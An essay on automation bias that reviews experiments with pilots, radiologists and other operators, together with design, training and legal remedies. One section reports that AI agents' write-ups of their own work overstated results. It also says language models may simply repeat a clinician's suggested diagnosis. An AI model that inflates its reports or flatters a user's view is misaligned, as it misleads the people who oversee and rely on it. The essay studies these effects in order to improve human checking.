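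AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane and others that had a more favourable result. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI that suggested a category for each case. In 30% of cases, the researchers had shifted the suggested category by one step. When the radiologists saw the suggestions before making their own judgment, they followed 36.1% of the altered ones. They followed 17.8% when the AI also displayed a heatmap, which colours the areas that influenced its output.

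The heatmaps came in the last of three rounds, so the radiologists had more practice by then and may have grown suspicious of the AI. The design may also have favoured the heatmaps. The researchers altered the category, but the map presumably still showed what the model had responded to, so a map with little colour beside an alarming category would reveal the alteration. That mismatch would not appear when a model makes its own mistake, because its map and category are then wrong together.

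This suggests that an explanation helps when it gives people something to compare with the image or the patient. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment with 24 chest X-ray tasks, six of them with wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, found mixed results for heatmaps and similar methods and more consistent benefits from showing comparable cases or the arguments for and against a diagnosis. Two of the studies it cites on reducing automation bias had only 10 and 16 participants.

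Unlike a gauge reading, a language model's answer can also depend on what the user has told it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concludes that what a clinician says can make a model's advice more accurate or more harmful. If a doctor mentions the diagnosis she has in mind, the model may therefore repeat it.

Suppose that she is 70% sure which of two diseases a patient has, and that a model which is right 90% of the time agrees with her. If the model judged the case independently, she can now be

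0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 95%

sure. But suppose that half the time the model merely repeats what she suggested. It then agrees with her in 95% of the cases where she is right and in 55% of those where she is wrong, and her confidence should rise only to

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55) = 80%

She is then four times as likely to be wrong as she would think if she took the agreement at face value. She can avoid the problem by asking before she mentions her own diagnosis.

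An AI's output may raise people's confidence without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any change. Those who changed a rating often said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. People don't always report accurately why they changed their minds, so eye tracking would better show who looked again.

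### An AI agent's report on its own work

When an AI agent carries out a task with many steps, such as writing and testing a program, its report on what it did is an automated cue for the person who assigned the task. The instruments are the log of the agent's actions, the files it changed and the output of its tests. The person makes an omission error if they do nothing because the agent left a failed test out of the report, and a commission error if they release the program because the agent reported the failed test as a success.

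AI systems' reports of their own work can be too favourable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method and found that their write-ups overstated the results. Accurate reports of completed steps can also mislead. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for a research project but made little progress on the research question. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A supervisor who checked only that the code ran would have found nothing wrong.

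No published study seems to have measured how often people open an agent's log before they accept its report. The other experiments suggest that many will not, because Skitka's students often failed even to glance at a display, and reading a log, which can run to thousands of lines, may take longer. But people who use agents for their own work, unlike students in a laboratory, suffer the consequences of errors, which could make them more careful.

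Partial checks offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose that a report makes 20 statements, two of them false, and a supervisor compares three at random with the log. The chance of catching at least one of the false ones is

1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18) = 28%

In the other 72% of cases, the supervisor finds three accurate statements and will probably trust the rest of the report more than before.

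A check of the report is also more reliable when it uses evidence the agent did not produce. If the agent wrote both the program and its tests, the two can agree because both reflect the same misunderstanding of the task, much as the map and the GPS agreed aboard the *Royal Majesty*. A log that other software records automatically is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own notes. The supervisor can also test the program on a case that the agent did not choose and whose correct answer is already known.

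## Training, reminders, accountability and a second person

An employer can simply tell people to check an aid, put a reminder on the screen, or have a second person watch the same displays. Skitka tested all three measures in her second experiment with the joystick and gauges, and most made no measurable difference.

The experiment involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Skitka told a third of the individuals and pairs that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map. She told another third that they must check every directive. The remaining third also had to check every directive, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of the displays showed the word "Verify" with every directive.

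In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same gauges and map while working through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for duties such as navigation and radio calls. Both knew they shared responsibility for monitoring.

About half of the participants missed at least one of the six unannounced events, and none of the measures changed that share significantly. Almost 80% followed two or more of the six wrong directives, and only the instructions affected that share.

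| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 | 43% |

Skitka concludes that explaining the errors works but ordering people to check does not. Her figures support only part of this. She reports a test value of 12.80 for the effect of instruction, but her means and standard deviations imply about 3.8. An intermediate step of the calculation gives 12.6, so someone probably copied the wrong number. The corrected value is still significant, since chance would produce differences this large in about 3% of such experiments. But chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the last two rows in about 12%. The order and the explanation together clearly did better than ordinary instruction, but it is uncertain how much the explanation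 added.

Published accounts also disagree about which errors the training reduced. The NASA report says it reduced commission errors but not omission errors, while the abstract of a 1998 conference paper says it reduced omissions. The journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), agrees with the NASA report, which also gives the means for commission errors, so the 1998 abstract is probably wrong.

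It makes sense that instruction would help more with commission errors than with omission errors, because students have a cue to check when a wrong directive appears but none when the automation fails to report a problem.

The "Verify" prompt had a similar limitation. It could not appear when the aid gave no message, and it accompanied correct and incorrect directives alike, so even after seeing it many times, a student could not use it to tell which directives to doubt.

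Parasuraman and Manzey go further in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, writing that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is true if "prevented" means eliminated, because even the best-instructed students followed 43% of the wrong directives. But it would be too pessimistic to treat this as a reason not to train people.

### Why a second person may not help

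On average, participants missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so pairs would have missed about 0.6 of the six events instead of 1.85. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, Skitka would almost certainly have detected a difference that large, although she could have failed to detect a reduction of half an event.

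The second person may have added so little partly because of social loafing, with each person leaving the monitoring to the other. Skitka cites research by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

Two people can also make the same mistake even when both try as hard as they would alone. They see the same flashing message and the same unremarkable gauges, so whatever draws one person's attention away from the gauges probably distracts the other too. A second observer helps most when the two are likely to miss different things.

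An audience may even strengthen the wrong habit. The psychologist Robert Zajonc theorized that the presence of other people makes a person more likely to do what they are already inclined to do. Skitka expected this to help because she assumed that students were inclined to watch the gauges. If they were inclined to follow the message instead, an audience would have made them more likely to follow it.

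The set-up may also have put the pairs at a disadvantage. A co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to look up from the multiplication and persuade the pilot to press a different button. The two students had just met and, unlike airline crews, had not practised such exchanges.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a parallel simulator study with professional two-pilot crews, published in 2001 as *Aircrews and automation bias*. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in these crews. But the study had no comparable group of pilots flying alone, so by itself it cannot show whether the second pilot prevented any errors.

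### Having to explain a decision

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify what they did. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes this from responsibility, which is an obligation that need not involve justifying anything afterwards. Accountability may reduce automation bias. In experiments by Tetlock that Wilkins cites, accountable people gave less weight to the first information they received, and an automated cue is often the first information an operator gets.

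In the 1998 cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had also found fewer errors among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance.

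These correlations between a feeling and a behaviour don't show that the feeling caused the behaviour. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more, whatever the airline says about accountability. A pilot who has just checked everything carefully may also be more willing to call herself accountable. Only the comparison between pilots who were and were not made accountable tests the effect of a policy, and in 1998 there was no difference between the two groups. Airline pilots may already expect to answer for every flight, in which case a further reminder from an experimenter would add little.

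The results with students are more encouraging. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students were accountable for. Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable. Accountability may have made students less ready to follow the worse aid, but this evidence is indirect. The difference would also disappear if accountability made students with the better aid do worse, perhaps by leading them to reject good advice.

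A third experiment found little benefit from encouraging accountability. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (Clegg, Vieane and colleagues, 2014), participants in a process-control task received instructions meant to make them either more or less engaged and accountable. After several routine faults, the diagnostic aid failed just as a new fault occurred. Participants became much worse at diagnosing and managing the fault, and the two sets of instructions made few differences. Accountability may be less useful here than when an aid gives wrong advice, because diagnosing a fault without the usual help takes skill as well as the motivation to look.

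The effect of accountability probably also depends on who people must answer to. Wilkins cites a review in which Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know the audience. Employees usually know their managers well. If a manager demands reasons only from those who overrule the computer, following it becomes the safer choice, and accountability could increase commission errors.

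It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Most of the experiments were short, and in earlier work the researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins tried to produce accountability without such a figure by telling half of 40 players of a computer game that they would be interviewed afterwards, and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared with an automated partner and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins did not measure whether players caught the automation's errors.

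### Letting trainees see the aid fail

People can easily accept a warning that an aid can fail and then forget it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested whether letting trainees experience the failures helps instead. The experiment used the simulated life-support system from the other Berlin experiments, with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults.

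All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. For half of them, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. For the other half, the aid announced and diagnosed all ten correctly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, failed to announce the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth, which was the last. The results cover 23 students. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which seem to leave out a few students in the second group.

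| | Experienced missed faults in training | Received only the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 2 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 2 of 11 | 2 of 9 |
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |

The effect in the first row is very large for such a small experiment, and the warning achieved little by itself. By the second unannounced fault, the group that had received only the warning had almost caught up, apparently because they had learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. The training therefore saved the others from missing one fault, which may matter a great deal if the first missed fault causes an accident.

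The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. About three-quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. By then both groups had experienced missed faults, which weakens the comparison. Their checking of the first nine diagnoses is a better test, because the aid had not yet failed anyone in the second group. Both groups opened only about 60% of the necessary readings, so experiencing missed faults had not made students more suspicious of the diagnoses.

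Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. In a further experiment with 45 people, those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept wrong diagnoses a week later.

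Bahner and colleagues think such specific learning is desirable in principle, since an aid can be good at one job and poor at another. They recommend that training include failures of every function of the aid. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but training cannot include failures that nobody has foreseen. Experience with familiar failures can even mislead people about unfamiliar ones, as it probably did on the *Royal Majesty*.

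Direct evidence on how long the benefit lasts covers only a few hours. The Berlin students who had seen an early wrong diagnosis kept up their extra checking for two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, longer than the simple learning rule predicts. Under that rule, with the same invented numbers as before, an operator whose estimate of the error rate had fallen to 5% would start checking again after one failure and stop after 11 correct messages. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), conclude that a failure affects people more strongly than a success, which would explain the difference.

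An aid at work may run for months without an obvious error, so an employer cannot tell from two hours of careful checking in a laboratory whether to repeat the training every month or every five years.

### Warning people about an AI's mistakes

Every physician in the Pakistani trial with ChatGPT had taken a course on AI, so the trial cannot show how many errors, if any, the course prevented.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave different instructions to 93 people who were selecting job applicants using a dashboard. The dashboard displayed an AI's assessments, with more detailed information a few clicks away. One group learned that the system could make errors, another learned that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group received only general information.

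The group warned about errors checked more on some measures. In the first task, they opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail, compared with 8.3 in the control group. Those told about their responsibility felt more responsible but checked no more than the control group. This may reflect Wilkins's distinction, because a person can feel responsible for a decision without expecting anyone to ask about it.

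Neither instruction significantly improved the choices. The warned group selected 4.39 suitable applicants in each task, and the control group selected 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Yet the warned group rated its own decisions more highly. A warning can apparently make people feel they have decided more carefully without measurably improving their decisions.

Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend warnings as a way to improve decisions, partly because participants who opened more pages chose better applicants (the correlation was 0.49 in the first task). But as with the pilots who felt accountable, diligent people may both check more and decide better, without the checking causing the better decisions. Still, the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. Even if checking more caused the whole correlation, the extra checking would have added only about a quarter of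 a suitable applicant per person in that task. The observed gain was 0.29 suitable applicants per person, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way.

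## Changing the display and the division of work

An operator who has decided to check still has to find the right reading, take it in and weigh it. Designers can make each step easier by changing the display, which training and warnings leave as it is. If operators do not look, the contradicting reading should be close to the aid's message, so that a glance is enough to check it. If they look at the reading but don't take it in, moving it closer won't help, and the display has to point out the conflict, for example by marking a flow rate that does not fit the diagnosis. If they see the conflict but weigh it badly, they need to know how reliable the aid is in that case.

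Software that can detect that a reading contradicts a diagnosis could usually withhold the diagnosis instead of marking the conflict. Marking is therefore most useful when two independent systems disagree and neither can determine which is correct. For example, an alarm that compared the GPS position with the Loran-C position could have warned the officers of the *Royal Majesty* many hours before the grounding.

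### A diagnosis or an instruction

Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can each make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are almost opposite, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the stall may make it worse. Pilots often cannot see the tail from the cockpit. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing an automated icing aid, surveyed regional airline pilots. Of the 386 who replied, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it.

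As part of that project, Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two ways of presenting the aid's output. Nine pilots had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display showing how to respond, and nine had no aid. Each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. The aid's output was right 70% of the time. The simulator shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, so the pilots could feel evidence for or against that output.

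Pilots without the aid stalled in 30% of cases. With the aid, the figure was 18% when its information was right and 89% when it was wrong. If these rates hold for all the approaches, the aid did more harm than good, because pilots who had it would have stalled in

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39%

of cases. To break even, the aid could have been wrong no more than about 17% of the time.

These figures combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, explain that a command lets the pilot skip thinking about the problem. With only a diagnosis, the pilot must still think about it to choose a response, and may notice that something doesn't fit.

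The explanation is plausible, but the difference may not be real. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration*, ran another icing experiment and did not find the difference again. The first experiment had nine pilots per group, so a few unusual pilots could have produced its result. The two displays may also differ less than they seem. A pilot who has learned one response for each ice location can follow "ice on the tail" with no more thought than a command.

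Bragg and colleagues recommend command displays when a pilot must respond at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and status displays when a wrong action would do serious harm or there is time to think. That advice doesn't settle which display to use in the case they were working on, because a stall caused by ice needs an immediate response and is dangerous to mishandle.

### Showing how sure the aid is

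McGuirl and Sarter mainly wanted to know whether pilots would use the aid better if they could see how its confidence changed. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others had a graph that showed whether its current confidence was high, variable or low. According to a summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), the pilots with the graph were less prone to automation bias. Many of them reported simply rejecting the aid's advice whenever its confidence was low, so they also rejected some advice that was right.

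An experiment in the 2024 paper had a less encouraging result. In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a label showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%.

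The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did respond to them. When the label was "somewhat confident", they took longer and rejected more of both the right and the wrong advice. They were less willing to agree but no better at telling whether the advice was right.

A calculation shows why this gains so little. Suppose the higher label raises the share of advice that students accept by five percentage points, and the lower label reduces it by five points, whether the advice is right or wrong.

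| Label, per 100 missions | Right advice | Wrong advice | Change in correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident, accept more | 90 | 10 | +4.5 − 0.5 = +4 |
| Somewhat confident, accept less | 60 | 40 | −3 + 2 = −1 |

The total gain is three correct choices in 200 missions, or 1.5 percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. All of it comes from the advice labelled as more confident. When operators were more sceptical of the less confident advice, they made slightly fewer correct choices, because that advice was still right more than half the time.

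In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, by contrast, the aid was right on only 25% of low-confidence trials. On those trials, the same five-point shift would gain 2.5 correct choices in 100, and always rejecting the advice would be a good policy. Confidence information helps people most when low confidence should change what they do. It helps little when low-confidence advice is still good and only slightly worse than the rest.

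The researchers expected the lower confidence label to help students by showing them when to look harder, especially when the display also showed the aid's reasoning. The students did spend more time on the less confident advice, but they didn't judge it any better. They had no other task to do at the same time, and the researchers suggest that confidence labels may be more useful to people who do. In earlier experiments, Wiczorek and Manzey found that people busy with another task benefited from alarms with several levels showing how likely a problem was.

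The label also has to be accurate. If a model is most confident about some of its worst mistakes, showing its confidence would encourage people to accept them.

### Showing what the aid took into account

The same experiment tested transparency, which means showing how the aid reached its recommendation. Every student used a simple display for half the missions and a fuller one for the other half. The fuller display graphed the scores the aid had calculated for each vehicle, with a symbol for every factor it had taken into account, such as rain on the route. By comparing the graphs with the map, a student could see when the aid had left something out or miscalculated its effect.

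With the fuller display, students made better use of the aid, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They used the aid better because they accepted more of its right advice. They did not reject significantly more of its wrong advice, so the display did not measurably reduce commission errors. An earlier experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had a similar result. Students accepted 94% of the right advice with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency, but did not reject wrong advice at significantly different rates.

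One reason may be that the graphs made some errors hard to notice. When the aid overlooked a factor, the only sign in the graph was a missing symbol, and people are poor at noticing what is absent, like the pilots who received the false fire message. A graph that looks complete may also reassure people who don't compare it with the map. A better test of the remedy for looking without seeing would use a display that lists every factor on the map and marks those the aid left out.

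Even so, such displays can be useful. If an aid is right three times out of four, people who accept more of its right advice without accepting more of its wrong advice will do better overall. But they can't count on the display to protect them when the aid fails.

### When the most helpful cue does the most harm

Designers usually try to make a cue quick and easy to follow, which can also make it easy to follow without checking. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, using a headset that projects images onto the wearer's view of a room. For each search, participants studied a picture of one object for five seconds, then looked for it among 48 objects in the room, all made of coloured toy blocks.

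Participants searched for an object without help or with one of three cues: an arrow that pointed to the object as they turned their heads, a small map that marked its position, or a picture of it that stayed in view. For half of the 56 participants, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials the object was not in the room, and the arrow and the map pointed to a similar-looking one. The correct response was to report that the object was missing.

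| | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Correct when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Correct overall, with 17% wrong cues | 76% | 74% |

The last row is calculated from the first two. Without a cue, people were right about 65% of the time. The arrow also made the search faster, whereas the picture made it slower than having no cue. People did almost as badly with a wrong map as with a wrong arrow.

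The arrow was therefore the best choice overall, even though it did the most harm when it failed. Its advantage in accuracy over the picture would disappear if about 23% of the cues were wrong. That threshold would be lower if a false identification mattered more than a missed target, as it would for a soldier deciding whom to shoot. Warden and colleagues also describe earlier research in which an arrow in a headset made soldiers more likely to overlook dangerous targets that it did not point to.

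Warden and colleagues attribute most of the errors with wrong arrows to people following the arrows blindly, which may overstate the effect. People with an arrow had to compare the object in front of them with a remembered picture, and the decoy differed from the target in only two respects, such as colour and shape, so even someone who checked carefully could have mistaken it for the target. The right comparison is with how often people without a cue chose the same decoy, but the 65% covers all their searches. Each person also received only two wrong cues of each kind.

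If memory was part of the problem, a designer could show the arrow and the picture together. The arrow would spare people the search, and the picture would make the final comparison easier. The experiment did not test this combination, and people in a hurry might look only at the arrow. But showing both would put the evidence for checking the cue beside it.

### How much of the work to automate

Mosier, Fischer and colleagues distinguish four stages of work that a machine can take over: drawing attention to information, combining it into a diagnosis, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automating later stages, or giving the person less control within a stage, raises the degree of automation.

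In the pooled analysis of 18 studies that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended against Jamieson and Skraaning, more automation improved routine work but made people worse at taking over after a breakdown. This trade-off looked much sharper in six studies that compared aids that only analyse information with aids that also choose the action. The sharper result suggests that designers should let the machine analyse and the person decide, but only two of the six studies seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin laboratory.

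The rule also doesn't fit all the evidence. In the Berlin life-support experiment, students followed a wrong diagnosis about equally often whether the aid only diagnosed the fault or also carried out the repair. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley and Kaber in which people did best when they assessed the situation and thought of the options themselves, and the machine only carried out their choice. Automating this last stage did no harm because people still did the thinking. The work left to the person may matter more than how late in the sequence the machine acts.

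A recent experiment in simulated air traffic control found an exception to the trade-off. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, had 192 people watch for aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. A simple aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that would come close and left the person to act. A more advanced aid resolved the conflicts itself. Participants had one aid or both, and the automation failed only once.

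| Automation provided | What failed | People who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Both | Resolving | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

The people who only had highlighting did far worse than those whose aid resolved the conflicts, although on the usual account they should have coped best because they were still doing most of the work. Bowden and colleagues conclude that they relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. They treated pairs that were not highlighted as needing no attention. The simpler form of automation thus caused an omission error, much like that of the mammogram readers who found fewer cancers when the program marked nothing.

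The second and third rows show when it pays to add highlighting to an aid that resolves conflicts. When only the resolving failed, the highlighted pair stood out, and people noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. When both failed, the highlighting made things worse. If *q* is the share of the resolving aid's failures in which the highlighting fails too, the addition reduces missed failures as long as

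(1 − *q*) × 8 > *q* × 15

which means that *q* must be below about 35%. Two functions that use the same radar data and the same software may well fail together more often than that. The gain of eight points is also small, about four people if the groups were equal in size, so the true limit could be quite different.

Another experiment from the same university had the opposite result. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students either highlighting or automatic resolution, and the students with highlighting were faster to deal with the conflicts that the automation missed. The automation failed on six of 30 conflicts, not just once, so these students had a chance to learn that a pair without highlighting could still be dangerous. The highlighting was also cruder. It marked every pair at the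 same altitude on converging paths, including many that would pass safely, so the students had to keep judging distances for themselves. Either difference could explain the reversal. With an aid that fails once a year, operators would lose the chance to learn from repeated failures, but cruder highlighting would still require them to judge distances.

Some researchers propose changing the division of work from moment to moment, such as by giving tasks back to an operator whose attention is fading. It is hard to know when to do this. Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes to ask the students about their workload, fatigue and trust. When students trusted the automation more than usual, they later caught more of its failures. In the team's previous study, however, higher trust was associated with slower responses. A system that handed work back whenever trust rose would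 have been relying on a signal associated with better performance in one study and worse performance in the other.

### Judging before the advice appears

A person who must answer before seeing the aid's advice cannot use the advice as a substitute for looking. Answering first also makes conflicts hard to overlook, because the person can compare their own answer with the aid's.

Suppose that a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time about which of two diseases a patient has, that an aid is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in

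0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%

of cases. Those cases include eight out of ten of the aid's errors. A doctor who takes a second look only after a disagreement can therefore concentrate on about a quarter of the patients and still have a chance to catch most of the mistakes. The remaining two in ten are cases where both are wrong in the same way, and nothing on the screen will reveal them.

This design requires the operator to make an unaided judgment in every case. If the aid was supposed to save the time this takes, the design removes most of the aid's benefit. It makes more sense where the aim is accuracy, as in reading scans, than where one person has to handle thousands of routine messages.

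*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs on 199 people. One required a decision before the AI's suggestion appeared, another made people wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they asked. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and employees who dislike a step will look for ways round it, such as entering any answer to make the advice appear.

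In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with an AI than without one, whether they saw its opinion before or after giving their own. But judging first may make people stick to their answer. The dermatologists in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues answered alone before they saw the AI's answer, and they would have been right more often if they had switched to it every time they disagreed. The experiment doesn't show that answering first caused this, since nobody saw the AI's answer first, but having people answer first to protect them from bad advice could also lead them to reject advice that is right.

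Making people ask for advice is a weaker measure. On the Portland flight in the flight-planning study, pilots who had to request a route searched for alternatives as little as those who got one automatically. A request takes a click and requires no thought about the problem.

Withholding advice can also reduce omission errors, but only in tasks with a definite beginning and end. A radiologist can finish reading a scan before the program's marks appear, so a missing mark cannot cut the first search short, although a radiologist who expects the marks may still search less carefully. A pilot monitoring an engine for hours cannot finish checking first, because the absence of a warning is apparent from the start.

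### Questions and warnings that slow people down

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two further tools for when people trust a machine too much. Both apply a principle they call epistemic friction, which means making it a little harder to accept an output without thinking.

The first tool is a Reflection Machine, an idea taken from work by Haselager and others on medical software. Before the doctor can act on the aid's advice, it displays questions about why the aid might have recommended this treatment, what else could explain the symptoms, or whether something about the patient is unusual. It makes no recommendation of its own. The second tool is a defeater, a built-in signal that the system's output may be unreliable in this case, so the operator has to consult other evidence before deciding.

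People might come to rely on the Reflection Machine as they did on the original aid, and may feel reassured when it raises no concern. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this risk limited because the machine asks questions and does not output facts. But they also suggest that it could point out inconsistent data or an atypical patient, and these are factual findings that can be wrong or missing. Their argument holds for a machine that asks the same general questions every time, but such a machine has the same weakness as the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment, which appeared with both good and bad advice and had no measurable effect.

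A defeater can avoid that weakness because it appears only when there is a reason for doubt. But it works only if the system detects that it is unreliable and the operator notices the signal. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* displayed a defeater of sorts, small letters marking its position as an estimate, but the officers overlooked them for more than a day. The red traffic light in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 was more conspicuous and may have contributed to the physicians' higher scores.

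Jovchevski and colleagues argue for a compulsory pause for reflection but don't test it in an experiment. They accept that it is useless to someone with only seconds to act, and recommend it for work that leaves at least some time to spare. For that work, the important unknowns are how many errors the questions prevent, how much time they add, and whether people still think about them after a hundred cases. A trial could measure all three by giving the questions to half the doctors in a clinic and following the decisions of both groups for several months, without planting any errors. The rule for a single check also applies here. If a pause takes 30 seconds and the aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, people spend more than eight hours pausing for each error. Even if the pauses reveal every error, catching one must save more time than that.

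### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also enable these people to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

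Awareness is a low standard. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew that they should look for other signs of a fire, and most of the Berlin trainees who had only been warned overlooked the first fault that the aid failed to announce. A company might try to meet this part of the article by adding a paragraph to the manual, which would probably change little. The duties to make the output interpretable and the system easy to overrule concern the design more directly, but the law still cannot ensure that operators check the displays.

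Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Skitka's pairs shared the monitoring and did no better than individuals, but two people who must each examine the match separately cannot leave the work to each other in the same way. They can still make the same mistake if they both see the system's result before judging for themselves.

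The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in areas such as hiring and credit. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date is therefore no longer a reliable guide to when a particular employer must comply.

In the United States, the division of work between health professionals and software affects which medical software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and is not meant to rely primarily on it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA cited automation bias as a reason to regulate software that offers a single answer or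 supports urgent decisions. Under revised guidance from January 2026, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The American test is whether a doctor could review the basis for the advice, regardless of whether doctors do. The users in Pew's study could have opened the sources under an AI summary, and they did so on 1% of the pages. To find out whether a design works, a regulator would have to ask for a trial in which the software is sometimes wrong, with a record of what the doctors consulted and decided.

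Rules about design also do little to change the employer's influence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats organisations as an influence on automation bias separate from users and technical design. A hospital could buy software with an excellent display and an easy override, then discourage its doctors from using either by demanding a long justification whenever they depart from a recommendation.
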